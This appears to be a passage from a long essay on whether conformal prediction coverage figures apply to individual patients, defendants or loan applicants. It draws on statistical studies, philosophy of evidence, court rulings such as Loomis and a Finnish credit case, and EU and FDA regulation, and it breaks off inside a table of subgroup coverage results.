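Suppose the pixels clearly show a cat and the classifier uses a fixed threshold. Its prediction set for this image is the same every time and either includes "cat" or doesn't, so coverage for the image is 0 or 1. Someone who says 90 percent is either expressing uncertainty about which it is or describing a larger group of images.

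The usual definition of pointwise coverage averages over calibration sets, so it can give a value between 0 and 100 percent. Suppose the image's score with its true label is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.83, so the classifier leaves the true label out of its prediction set. If 30 percent of calibration sets would have given a threshold of at least 0.85, the image's pointwise coverage would be 30 percent. But that is an average over classifiers that could have been built, and the existing one still leaves out the true label.

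A patient's record usually doesn't determine her diagnosis. If 80 of every 100 people with her exact record have a disease on the list, pointwise coverage with a fixed threshold is 80 percent, even though each person already has a particular disease. The 80 percent is still a frequency in a group, though a very narrow one, and adding another blood test to the record could change it.

A probability that belongs to the individual is most plausible for an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, discusses a patient with a 10 percent chance of a stroke in the next five years. If a system's prediction set for him contains only "no stroke", its coverage is 90 percent, and perhaps nothing yet makes the prediction right or wrong. But if his arteries and everything that will happen to him already determine the outcome,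 the coverage is again 0 or 1. Dawid's approach allows 90 percent in either case, as long as people understand it as relative to the forecaster's information.

### Fuller's proposal and Devanesan's reply

Doctors often talk as if each patient had a risk of her own. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, discusses a chart that the Mayo Clinic uses to explain statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In the chart, three of 100 low-risk people will have a heart attack within ten years without the drug, and two will with it. A doctor might tell a patient that the drug lowers her risk from 3 to 2 percent. Fuller argues that this makes sense only if her risk is a propensity, a physical tendency in her body, because a statin acts on arteries and not on the doctor's beliefs.

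He has several objections to reading the 3 percent this way. Heart attacks result from mechanisms such as the rupture of a fatty plaque, and nobody has established that these involve chance. Even if they do, patients' propensities may differ widely, since rates of heart attack and stroke range from under 1 percent to over 50 percent in common subgroups, so the average could be wrong for most people. Treating the average as everyone's own risk also suggests that everyone benefits from the drug, which may lead to overtreatment. Nor do the trials show that the statin prevented only one heart attack per 100 people, since it might have prevented three and caused two.

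Epidemiologists count outcomes in a population, as one might count the colored balls in an urn. They don't examine a single patient as one would examine a die, by counting its faces and checking its balance. Fuller therefore proposes that the 3 percent is a credence. A doctor who knows only the proportions in the population should be 3 percent confident that her patient will have a heart attack. She can form a second credence of 2 percent for the same patient with treatment, and compare the two when deciding whether to prescribe the drug. Her credence isn't mistaken if patients differ in ways she can't see, because it represents her uncertainty about those differences.

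Devanesan replied that the reference class problem remains, because a patient may be a diabetic, a smoker and an athlete, and the doctor still has to decide which group's rate should guide her credence. In another example, a patient takes two drugs whose separate effects are known. When the drugs are combined, their effects might add up, cancel out or become harmful, and Devanesan holds that a doctor cannot rationally adopt any credence without evidence about the interaction. Devanesan's solution is to build a causal model from the population data, use it to estimate the patient's propensity, and set the credence to match.

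Fuller partly anticipated the objection. He assumed that the doctor has no other evidence, suggested that she could update her credence if she had some, and admitted that the credence still reflects a fact about the population rather than facts particular to the person. His proposal explains what kind of thing a patient's probability is, and Devanesan's objection concerns its value, so one can accept both. For coverage, Fuller's reading permits a credence of 90 percent for a patient about whom the doctor knows nothing relevant, but it doesn't provide a number for the woman of 34.

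Devanesan's position also has a gap. A doctor who must decide about a biopsy today needs a credence to act on, as Devanesan concedes, even if nobody has studied how age and presentation interact. In that case, the doctor can only adopt an assumption, such as one of those in the table, and say that it is an assumption.

### A Bayesian version of conformal prediction

Bayesian statisticians calculate probabilities for unknown quantities given the observed data, which sounds like what a patient wants. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) applies this approach to conformal prediction, with the system's expected loss on new cases as the unknown quantity. If each miss counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is the miss rate.

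The 99 calibration scores from the hospital example divide the population into 100 slices, ordered from lowest to highest score. Nobody knows how large the slices are, but if the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every combination of sizes is equally probable, whatever that distribution is. With the threshold at the 90th smallest score, the misses are the patients in the top ten slices. Those slices contain 10 percent of the population on average, which is the ordinary conformal guarantee.

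The hospital's miss rate may differ from this average, and the Bayesian calculation gives a 46 percent probability that it exceeds 10 percent. To have at least a 95 percent probability that the rate is no higher than 10 percent, the hospital would have to use the 95th smallest score as its threshold, which would make the prediction sets larger.

For other losses, such as the share of objects a system overlooks in a photograph, Snell and Griffiths assign each slice the largest loss it could contain, given the observed losses on either side. The bound is then

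U₁ℓ₁ + U₂ℓ₂ + … + Uₙℓₙ + Uₙ₊₁B,

where the U's are the unknown slice sizes, the ℓ's are the observed losses in increasing order, and B is the largest possible loss. Because this is a worst case, it holds for any prior consistent with the data, and the user doesn't have to choose one.

They compared their method with conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to such losses but controls only the average. In 10,000 simulated trials with ten calibration cases each, conformal risk control exceeded the target risk in 20.92 percent of trials and the Bayesian method in 0.11 percent. The Bayesian method was more conservative than necessary, since up to 5 percent of trials were allowed to exceed the target. On a collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration cases, conformal risk control exceeded the target in 43.76 percent of trials and the Bayesian method in 5.11 percent.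 The Bayesian method's prediction sets were only slightly larger there, averaging 3.04 labels rather than 2.93.

Snell and Griffiths quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who said that an astronaut leaving for Mars would take little comfort from a confidence statement about the average life of an imaginary population of spacecraft. She would prefer a probability that her own will keep working. Snell and Griffiths's method replaces one imaginary population, the calibration sets that the hospital might have collected but didn't, with the set it has, and conditions on the losses in that set. The astronaut would learn more about her fleet this way but nothing about her own spacecraft, because the method doesn't condition on anything about the individual case. Every patient, whatever her age or symptoms, gets the same distribution for the same average miss rate.

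A full Bayesian model does use the patient's features to assign a probability to each possible diagnosis. One can then list the most probable diagnoses until their probabilities add up to 90 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the coverage of such lists depends on assumptions that are often wrong or impossible to verify. They suggest using the Bayesian model's probabilities as the conformal score, which preserves marginal coverage even if the model is wrong. This guarantee does not extend to the Bayesian probability for the individual patient.

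### Accurate models that disagree about a patient

The main evidence against trusting individual figures comes from medicine, where researchers have compared models that perform about equally well. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, studied QRISK2, the model that British doctors used to decide whom to offer statins. They used the records of 3,855,660 patients in England to build a model with the same risk factors as QRISK2. They then built versions that added further risk factors, the calendar year and the patient's region. The last version also improved the estimates of missing measurements.

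Among women to whom the original version gave a ten-year risk between 9 and 10 percent, the fullest version gave the middle 95 percent risks from 4.4 to 16.3 percent. The original version's confidence intervals for these women ran only from about 9.1 to 9.9 percent. For men, the fullest version's range was 4.6 to 15.8 percent. Yet a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 for women and from 0.84 to 0.85 for men. Doctors offered statins at a risk of 10 percent, and Pate and colleagues estimated that switching to the fullest version would move 3.8 million people in England below that threshold.

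More data reduces only part of the disagreement. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk at each of three sample sizes and applied them all to the same 100 patients. For each sample size, they used 594 combinations of choices, such as model type, the definition of tumor size and the hospital that supplied the data, and trained a model for each combination on each of 100 random samples.

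| | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average range of one patient's risk, preferred method only | 22 points | 4 points |
| Average range of one patient's risk, all choices | 46 points | 39 points |
| Models that disagree with the majority decision, all choices | 12% | 11% |

The ranges again leave out the most extreme 5 percent of estimates. With the larger samples, the models gave a patient with cancer a higher risk than a patient without it 93 percent of the time on average. But the figure was as low as 83 percent for some models, so part of the 39 points comes from models that a careful hospital would reject. The 10,000 patients were also synthetic, generated from about 1,000 real ones.

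Even when the method stays the same, a small sample can leave a patient's estimated risk very uncertain. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack with a model built on 500 patients, and refitted it many times on resampled data. One person's estimated risk was 24 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 8 to 58 percent. Estimates from a model built on 40,830 patients varied far less.

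The most recent comparison suggests that simple checks can explain some of the largest differences between models' predictions for the same person. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to data from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. All five used the same six facts about each patient and ranked patients about equally well. For one patient, logistic regression predicted a risk of 36 percent, a neural network predicted 37 percent, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted 3 percent. The random forest was poorly calibrated (its predicted risks didn't match observed rates), whereas the other two were well calibrated.

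Despite good calibration, the models still differed in an important way. Doctors in this field act on a risk as low as 2 percent. At that threshold, logistic regression identified 98 percent of the patients who had a clot and the neural network only 82 percent.

### Arguing with a model

A defender of the model view can reply that people can find and discuss the causes of these disagreements. The largest cause in Pate and colleagues' study was the calendar year. Cardiovascular disease had become about 4 percent less common each year, and the original version did not account for this, so it overestimated the risk of present-day patients. Lagerweij, Moons and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretation of CVD risk predictions in clinical practice*, note that cardiovascular models may also predict different sets of outcomes. Two models can therefore give the same patient different numbers.

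The 90 percent figure gives a patient much less to argue with than a logistic regression, which at least shows how it combines her age and presentation. A doctor who applies the figure to the woman of 34 also assumes that neither matters, but the figure doesn't show that assumption.

Still, an argument about a model may be impossible to settle. Procedures for reconciling two models find errors only in groups large enough to measure, and the clinic has just 20 patients like this woman. Barreñada and colleagues hold that truly individual risks don't exist, and they accept that two equally useful models may lead to opposite treatment recommendations for one person. They think a hospital can justify using a model by its benefit to the population, provided that doctors use it to inform their discussion with the patient and not to dictate the decision. This is a sensible policy for hospitals, but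 it relies on the average benefit across patients and doesn't give the patient a probability of her own.

A patient may not need an exact estimate of her risk. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* points out that an interval from 30 to 95 percent may not matter if a doctor would treat every risk in that range as high. The interval matters more when it includes the risk at which the decision changes, and even small technical choices can matter then. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5 percent. The fitted formula gives 5.1 percent, but averaging over the uncertainty in its constants gives 4.7 percent, which reverses the decision.

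Only one of the four assumptions is a reason against a biopsy for the 34-year-old woman, so her doctor just has to judge whether a rare presentation makes the system less reliable for young patients too. The doctor could start by finding out why the system missed the 60 patients with rare presentations.

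## The view that a person is owed a decision on her own case, and what the law asks

On the fifth view, even if the clinic found a probability for the 34-year-old woman that nobody could fault, it might not justify a decision about her. Supporters of this view hold that a person facing a serious decision has a claim to a judgment on her own case, and that a group figure, however accurate, can be the wrong kind of basis for that judgment. The claim is strongest when one party decides against another, as when a court sentences a defendant or a lender turns down an applicant. It is weaker when a patient chooses her own treatment, because nobody is imposing the decision on her.

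### Taxis, pellets and lottery tickets

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a Mrs. Smith who swerves to avoid a weaving taxi, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She could not see the taxi's color. The town has two taxi companies, and Red Cab operated six of every ten cabs there that night, so the probability that one of its cabs caused the crash is 60 percent. In a civil suit, Mrs. Smith only has to show that her claim is more probable than not. Yet most people are uncomfortable making Red Cab pay on this evidence. Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed this reaction empirically and call it the Wells effect.

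The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. Thomson also imagines two men, Tice and Simonson, who independently shoot at Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson five, and a single pellet kills Summers, so the probability that Tice fired it is 95 percent. In a survey that Thomson cites, more than two-thirds of judges equated proof beyond a reasonable doubt with a probability of 95 percent or less. By their standard, a court could convict Tice of murder, while Simonson, who also tried to kill Summers, would face only a charge of attempted murder.

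Thomson suspects that people feel these cases lack evidence causally connected to the fact in dispute, which she calls individualized evidence. If a witness reported that the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain the report. If a party Red Cab gave its drivers that evening had turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain the crash. If a drunk driver had hit a parked car with a red cab four blocks further on, his drunkenness would explain both accidents. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection to this accident.

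Thomson accepts some statistics as individualized evidence. Suppose a man says that a company refused to hire him because of his race, and he shows that the racial makeup of its workforce is very different from that of the local population. These statistics qualify because an intention to discriminate would explain both them and the refusal. She does not think that individualized evidence always makes a claim more probable than purely statistical evidence does, because an eyewitness may be less reliable than a good statistic.

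It matters, in her account, because it makes a correct judgment more than luck. Suppose a man knows that his friend holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. He can be 95 percent confident that the friend will lose, but he doesn't know it. If he claims to know it and tells the friend to throw the tickets away, the friend can complain even if the tickets turn out to be worthless. Someone who knew that the seller had torn up the friend's ticket stubs before the draw would have a better reason, because that fact ensures the friend will lose. Thomson calls such a reason a guarantee. She argues that the more someone would lose by relying on a mistaken claim, the surer one should be of having a guarantee before inviting them to rely on it. A guilty verdict imposes a loss directly. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize her view as requiring that a correct verdict not be just luck.

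A conformal guarantee doesn't ensure that any particular prediction set is right, so it is not a guarantee in Thomson's sense. A doctor who relies on the coverage level to tell the 34-year-old woman "I know you have one of these three diseases" is like the man with the lottery. The doctor could instead say that such lists are right for 90 percent of patients, which doesn't imply that the matter is settled for this woman.

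The list is better evidence than the coverage level. The woman's disease causes her symptoms, and the model uses her symptoms to produce the list, so the list is individualized evidence about her disease. The coverage level resembles a witness's record of accuracy. A court that hears a witness say the cab was red may want to know how often such witnesses are right, and that figure also comes from other cases. Thomson's argument is therefore much stronger against a prediction set whose inputs have no causal connection to the outcome, as when a lender predicts repayment from an applicant's first language.

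### John Hope Franklin at the Cosmos Club

The historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, belonged to the Cosmos Club in Washington, where most of the attendants and few of the members were black. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* recounts that a white woman handed him her coat check as he walked through the club one day and ordered him to bring her coat. He suggested that she try a uniformed attendant, adding that "all of the club attendants were in uniform".

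Suppose 27 of the club's 30 attendants and three of the 200 members present were black. Then 90 percent of the 30 black people in the building were attendants. Someone who knew only Franklin's race could have concluded by direct inference that he was 90 percent likely to be an attendant. But the woman could see that he wasn't in uniform, and all the attendants were, so the right figure was zero. Roth and Tolbert therefore treat her mistake as a bad choice of reference class.

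Their diagnosis suggests one reply to the demand for individual judgment, that all evidence about a person depends on generalizations from other people. A judge who reads a defendant's criminal record relies on what people with such records have done, and a jury that believes a witness relies on its experience of other witnesses. If nobody can judge a person without such generalizations, the useful question is which facts about her the decision-maker left out.

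This explains what went wrong at the Cosmos Club, but it doesn't explain Thomson's murder case, where the jury has every available fact and convicting Tice still seems wrong. It also doesn't cover a version of Franklin's story in which the attendants wore ordinary evening dress. There, 90 percent would have been the best available figure, and Franklin would still have had reason to resent the order. The woman risked little by guessing, the insult fell on him, and she could have asked whether he worked there. Bolinger had a similar wrong in mind in the case of Alfred, the rodeo spectator.

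### Burri's case for rules instead of individual risks

Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, objects to individual figures for another reason. Many moral theories permit a risky act, such as driving a car, if the risk it imposes on others is small enough. Burri argues that a conscientious person can rarely calculate that risk, because she can think of more relevant factors than she has data to measure.

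Her main example is the owner of a pit bull named Faustus. From national statistics, the owner estimates that there is one accident for every 730,000 hours of dog walking. Faustus belongs to a breed with a dangerous reputation and lives in a crowded area, but he is good-natured, usually stays on a leash and has an experienced owner. The owner might guess that the breed multiplies the risk by ten and the crowding by two, then divide by five for her experience, by two for his temperament and by two for the leash. These guesses cancel out, so her estimate is still the national average. If studies showed that the breed multiplies the risk by a thousand, her estimate of the risk would be a hundred times higher.

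Burri thinks an ideal reasoner in this position would usually decline to name a number. If the morality of walking a dog depended on that number, there would often be no fact about whether the owner may take Faustus out, which Burri finds implausible. She grants that an average can sometimes settle the matter. When an experienced owner walks a friendly Labrador on a leash in the countryside, every known factor lowers the risk, so the average is an upper limit. The average is not a limit in either direction when some factors raise the risk and others lower it, as age and presentation do for the woman of 34.

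Burri thinks people should follow rules of due care based on data about society as a whole, with exceptions where a rule's purpose calls for them. For example, a retired police dog handler might skip a compulsory training course because she already has the skills it teaches. A beginner should hesitate to adopt an aggressive dog strong enough to overpower him, even if he could obey the leash law.

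A hospital could apply the same idea by having a second doctor review the prediction set of every patient with a rare presentation. The high miss rate among such patients would justify the rule, and the woman of 34 would get the review without the hospital having to estimate or defend a figure for her own risk. The hospital would still need group figures to choose the rule, and it would have to decide which groups need one.

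### A risk score at sentencing

The defendant in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares information about a defendant with data on similar offenders. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

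Loomis argued, among other things, that the score denied him an individualized sentence. COMPAS's own guide described risk assessment as predicting group behavior and "not about prediction at the individual level". The state's corrections department gave the example of a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offense. A defense expert compared the scores to those insurers use for groups of drivers. He added that the court did not know which state's population COMPAS had compared Loomis with.

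The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that a score can help a judge individualize a sentence by adding to the other information she has, but that a sentence determined by the score would raise constitutional problems. It therefore barred judges from using scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

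The court also required a written warning in every presentence report that contains the scores. The warning must state that the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

This warning doesn't explain how a judge should use the score. If most people with Loomis's score reoffend, that is a reason to expect the same of him unless something sets him apart. The judge therefore needs to know the group's rate and which facts the tool leaves out. The corrections department gave its own staff more practical advice. The department expected them to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances it doesn't account for.

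*State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica report republished in Urban Milwaukee, suggested that judges may also find it hard to keep a high score from influencing them. The trial judge said that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score, and the justices concluded that he had given it little or no weight, so they did not have to decide what should happen when a score changes the sentence.

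Suppose a similar tool gave judges prediction sets with 90 percent coverage, so that a defendant's set might contain "will reoffend", "will not reoffend" or both. Under the Wisconsin rules, a judge could consider the set if the report warned her that the 90 percent came from group data and if her other reasons supported the sentence on their own. If the developer had calibrated the tool on defendants from other states, Wisconsin's defendants might not be exchangeable with them, and coverage could fall below 90 percent even on average. The court required a warning about the lack of a local study but did not make judges wait for one. It also set no minimum accuracy for the groups a defendant belongs to.

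### A refused loan in Finland

In July 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company had checked its own records and a credit register for payment defaults and found none. It relied on a score that reflected how common bad credit records were among people of his gender, age, first language and place of residence, and did not ask about his income or finances. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

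Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in 2018, in decision 216/2017, that the company had discriminated on several grounds at once. It prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine of 100,000 euros to enforce the ban. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) quotes the tribunal's explanation that a credit assessment must concern the individual's own credit behavior, credit history, income and assets. A lender could not base its decision solely on a model built on "the behaviour and characteristics of others".

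Taken literally, this would rule out almost any statistical credit model, since a model that uses income also depends on how other people with that income repaid. Sargeant and Magnusson offer a more workable reading of the ruling, which distinguishes variables that belong in a true model of who repays, such as income and debts, from variables such as hair length that merely correlate with other things. The tribunal found that the lender had not shown that general data about an area reveal anything about one resident's ability to repay. Thomson's distinction supports the same reading, because a steady income helps a person repay a loan and her neighbors' defaults ordinarily do not.

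Predictive accuracy would not have been a complete defense, however, because the law can forbid basing a decision on a group figure even when the figure is accurate. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2020), reminded banks that the tribunal considered the use of gender prohibited without exception and the use of first language particularly reprehensible. Age might be acceptable, mainly for young applicants. Sargeant and Magnusson describe a similar limit on insurers, who could use actuarial data to assess risk by sex until 2012, when a European Court of Justice ruling ended the practice.

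A conformal coverage guarantee would not have helped Svea Ekonomi either, because it holds for any score, including one that uses only gender, language, age and address. Even if the lender calibrated its sets separately for each language group, so that coverage was 90 percent in all of them, it would still be refusing an applicant without examining his finances.

Lenders could use prediction sets in a way that fits the ruling better. FIN-FSA notes that Finnish law generally allows statistical methods to complement verified information about a customer's income and finances. A lender could calculate the sets from that information. If a set contained both "will repay" and "will default", the model could not classify the applicant, and the lender could ask for more documents and examine the case more closely.

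The ban on gender also restricts one remedy for uneven coverage. If a lender calibrates separately for men and women, a man and a woman with the same finances could receive different prediction sets and different decisions. The tribunal prohibited letting gender affect the credit decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, by contrast, accepted the use of gender in COMPAS because it made the scores more accurate, although Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim. A lender can still count the misses among men and women afterward and use the results to decide whether to keep the system, because the count doesn't change anyone's prediction set.

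### What regulators ask for

In a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the ombudsman who brought the case said that other lenders besides the Finnish one also appeared to score applicants without assessing their individual solvency. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice from the European Union's data protection board, reports that Finland's data protection ombudsman separately ordered the company to explain to the applicant the logic of its automated decision-making, the role this played in the refusal and the consequences for him. Such an explanation might help an applicant discover a fact that the lender left out, but it does not by itself entitle him to a new decision.

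The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires broader disclosure for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe, when appropriate, how the system performs for the specific persons or groups on whom it is meant to be used. A provider can measure a success rate only over many cases, so in practice this duty concerns groups, although the words "specific persons" might suggest a duty to report accuracy for one individual.

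Neither article mentions coverage or sets a minimum accuracy for every group. A provider could declare 90 percent coverage overall and 70 percent for patients with rare presentations, and it would not have to raise the lower figure unless a regulator judged it inappropriate for the system's purpose.

Under the original Act, these duties begin on August 2, 2026 for uses such as credit scoring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider should therefore check which timetable is in force.

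One prohibition in the Act is closer to the Finnish tribunal's position. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Like the Finnish and Wisconsin rulings, the Article allows group data to supplement other evidence about a person but not to replace it.

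Other rules accept group evidence as a justification. For example, Sargeant and Magnusson note that British insurers may treat customers differently because of pregnancy or marriage if they rely on sound actuarial data and act reasonably. The insurer does not have to show that the data hold for the individual customer.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups of patients, along with the uncertainty in those estimates. The agency's guidance is not legally binding, whether in draft or final form. A manufacturer that followed this advice for the clinic's system would report 70 percent coverage for the 200 patients with rare presentations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 63 to 76 percent. If the system had covered 14 of the 20 young patients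 with rare presentations, the estimate for them would also be 70 percent, but the interval would run from about 48 to 85 percent.

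## How far coverage for recognisable groups departs from the stated level

A patient would learn more from such subgroup reports if coverage differed more between groups. If every group that a doctor could recognise had close to 90 percent coverage, using 90 percent for one patient would rarely be misleading. Researchers have measured group coverage for patients, house prices and the answers of language models. When they used the same threshold for all groups, coverage matched the stated level in some groups and fell about three to eight percentage points short in others. Some shortfalls exceeded 30 points when researchers set separate thresholds for very small groups.

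### One hospital, one calibration set

Even if all its groups are alike, a hospital's coverage depends on the one calibration set it uses. We can work out how far coverage may stray from 90 percent by replacing each score with the share of the population whose scores are no higher. These shares behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so, as *On conformal prediction* notes, the result is the same for any continuous distribution of scores.

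The hospital's coverage is the share of patients whose scores are at or below its threshold. With 100 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest calibration score, so the coverage is distributed like the 91st smallest of 100 numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

Such a number follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. If no scores are tied, coverage given the calibration set follows

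Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The mean is (n + 1 − l)/(n + 1), and the variance is l(n + 1 − l)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)). For 100 patients, l is 10, which gives the mean of 90.1 percent and the standard deviation of three points mentioned earlier. The spread depends heavily on the number of calibration cases:

| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
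|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 19.7% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11.2% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) observed this spread in a real task. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue to recognise nine tissue types, then calibrated it many times on different small sets. With 10 calibration images, 19 percent of the calibrations gave less than 85 percent coverage, almost exactly as the formula predicts, although average coverage was above 90 percent, as guaranteed. With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared.

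These results complicate the view that the 90 percent level describes the procedure, because the procedure that has this coverage includes collecting a new calibration set each time. Kladny and colleagues consider frequent recalibration infeasible in clinical practice. Someone who holds this view can reply that the hospital should collect more cases or ask for a guarantee about its own calibration set.

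*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee of this kind for engineering, where a designer may want a separate margin of error for each region of an aircraft but have little data for some regions. No method based on ranking scores can give a strong guarantee from very few cases. Even if the hospital uses the largest of its n scores as the threshold, coverage is below 90 percent with probability 0.9ⁿ. It takes 29 cases to bring that probability under 5 percent.

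An unlucky calibration set gives everyone a threshold that is too low, so it doesn't explain why one group has lower coverage than another under the same threshold.

### Patients with skin lesions and Alzheimer's disease

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested conformal prediction on photographs of seven skin conditions, with 500 calibration images. Overall coverage matched the stated level, but the prediction sets covered nevi (ordinary moles) more often than that and every other condition, including melanoma, less often. The results are averages over five neural networks and ten calibration sets for each, so one unlucky calibration set can't account for the difference.

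A doctor can't use this finding to adjust the coverage figure for a patient, because she doesn't know beforehand whether the patient has melanoma, so the melanoma cases are not a relevant subset in Buehler's sense. But a clinic can learn from it that its misses may be concentrated among the patients whom a miss harms most, as in the biopsy example.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of Alzheimer's disease forecasts in groups that doctors can recognise, such as those defined by age or symptom severity. Their models used data from one visit to predict brain and cognitive measurements 12, 24 and 48 months later. The researchers counted a later visit as covered only if every measurement fell within its predicted range. For each attribute, such as age, they chose the group at highest risk before looking at its coverage.

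The table gives results at the 90 percent level for one of the paper's two models in ADNI, a cohort of 400 people. Each round of the test used about 73 calibration patients.

| Group | Test visits | Coverage with one threshold for everyone | Coverage with a separate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| Non-white | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% |
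| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 55 | 89.1% | 70.9% |
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% |
| Most severe dementia ratings | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% |

With a single threshold, coverage was lowest among patients with the most severe ratings, at 82.5 percent (33 of 40 visits). Even if the visits were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 68 to 91 percent, so chance could explain the shortfall from 90 percent. The low coverage in two other groups is more convincing because it recurred in a second cohort of 658 people. Coverage for people aged 80 or over was 85.4 percent in the first cohort and 84.8 percent in the second, and for people with two copies of the risk gene it was 86.7 and 86.5 percent.

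Across both cohorts and both models, coverage for groups at high clinical risk fell short of the stated level by an average of 6.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 8.9. Groups defined by sex, age, education or race had an average shortfall of zero, but coverage was about five points short for people aged 80 or over and up to nine points short for those with little education.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the shortfalls under a common threshold to larger forecast errors in these groups, which more calibration cases don't fix. Among the larger groups, those that needed a higher threshold relative to the common one tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.83). This supports the view that a statement about one person needs a model of that person. An analyst who can model how large the forecast error is likely to be for a patient has reason to expect coverage above or below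 90 percent, even before counting the misses among similar patients.

The separate thresholds failed because some groups had so few calibration patients that the usual rule would have made the ranges infinitely wide. Zhong and colleagues used the largest observed score instead, which gives coverage of only n/(n + 1) for a group with n calibration patients, or 80 percent with four. They then combined calibration scores from several rounds and stopped any group's threshold from falling below the common one. These changes raised coverage for the most severe ratings to 90 percent but made the ranges about twice as wide.

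Other medical studies have found similar gaps. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) reports that a single population-wide band gave unequal coverage across groups in forecasts of brain volume.

Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, found that a standard method reached 90 percent coverage overall on hospital records but covered several clinically important groups less often. They were proposing a way to correct such gaps, so they had a reason to choose data in which gaps occur.

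Average coverage can also be a good guide to coverage within groups. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) examined skin lesions by age, sex and body part, and mouth lesions by habits such as smoking. Coverage was fairly stable across most groups, while the size of the prediction sets varied. Such a system can give harder cases larger sets without missing the correct diagnosis more often. On the view that the stated level applies to a patient when no relevant fact is left out, a doctor who knew only these facts would usually have little reason to abandon it.

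### House prices, smokers and medical visits

Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCS-UQ*, compared methods on 17 datasets with between 768 and 53,940 cases, using 80 percent of each for training and calibration. One conformal method gave every case a range of the same width. Another widened the range where a second model expected larger errors. Both had overall coverage close to the 90 percent target on every dataset. Agarwal and colleagues then divided the cases by the feature that mattered most for the prediction. These are seven of the results:

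| Quantity predicted | Where fixed-width ranges fell short | Where adaptive ranges fell short |
|---|---|---|
| House prices in Miami | Houses over 2,850 square feet | Nowhere |
| House prices in California | Areas with median incomes over $70,000 | Nowhere |
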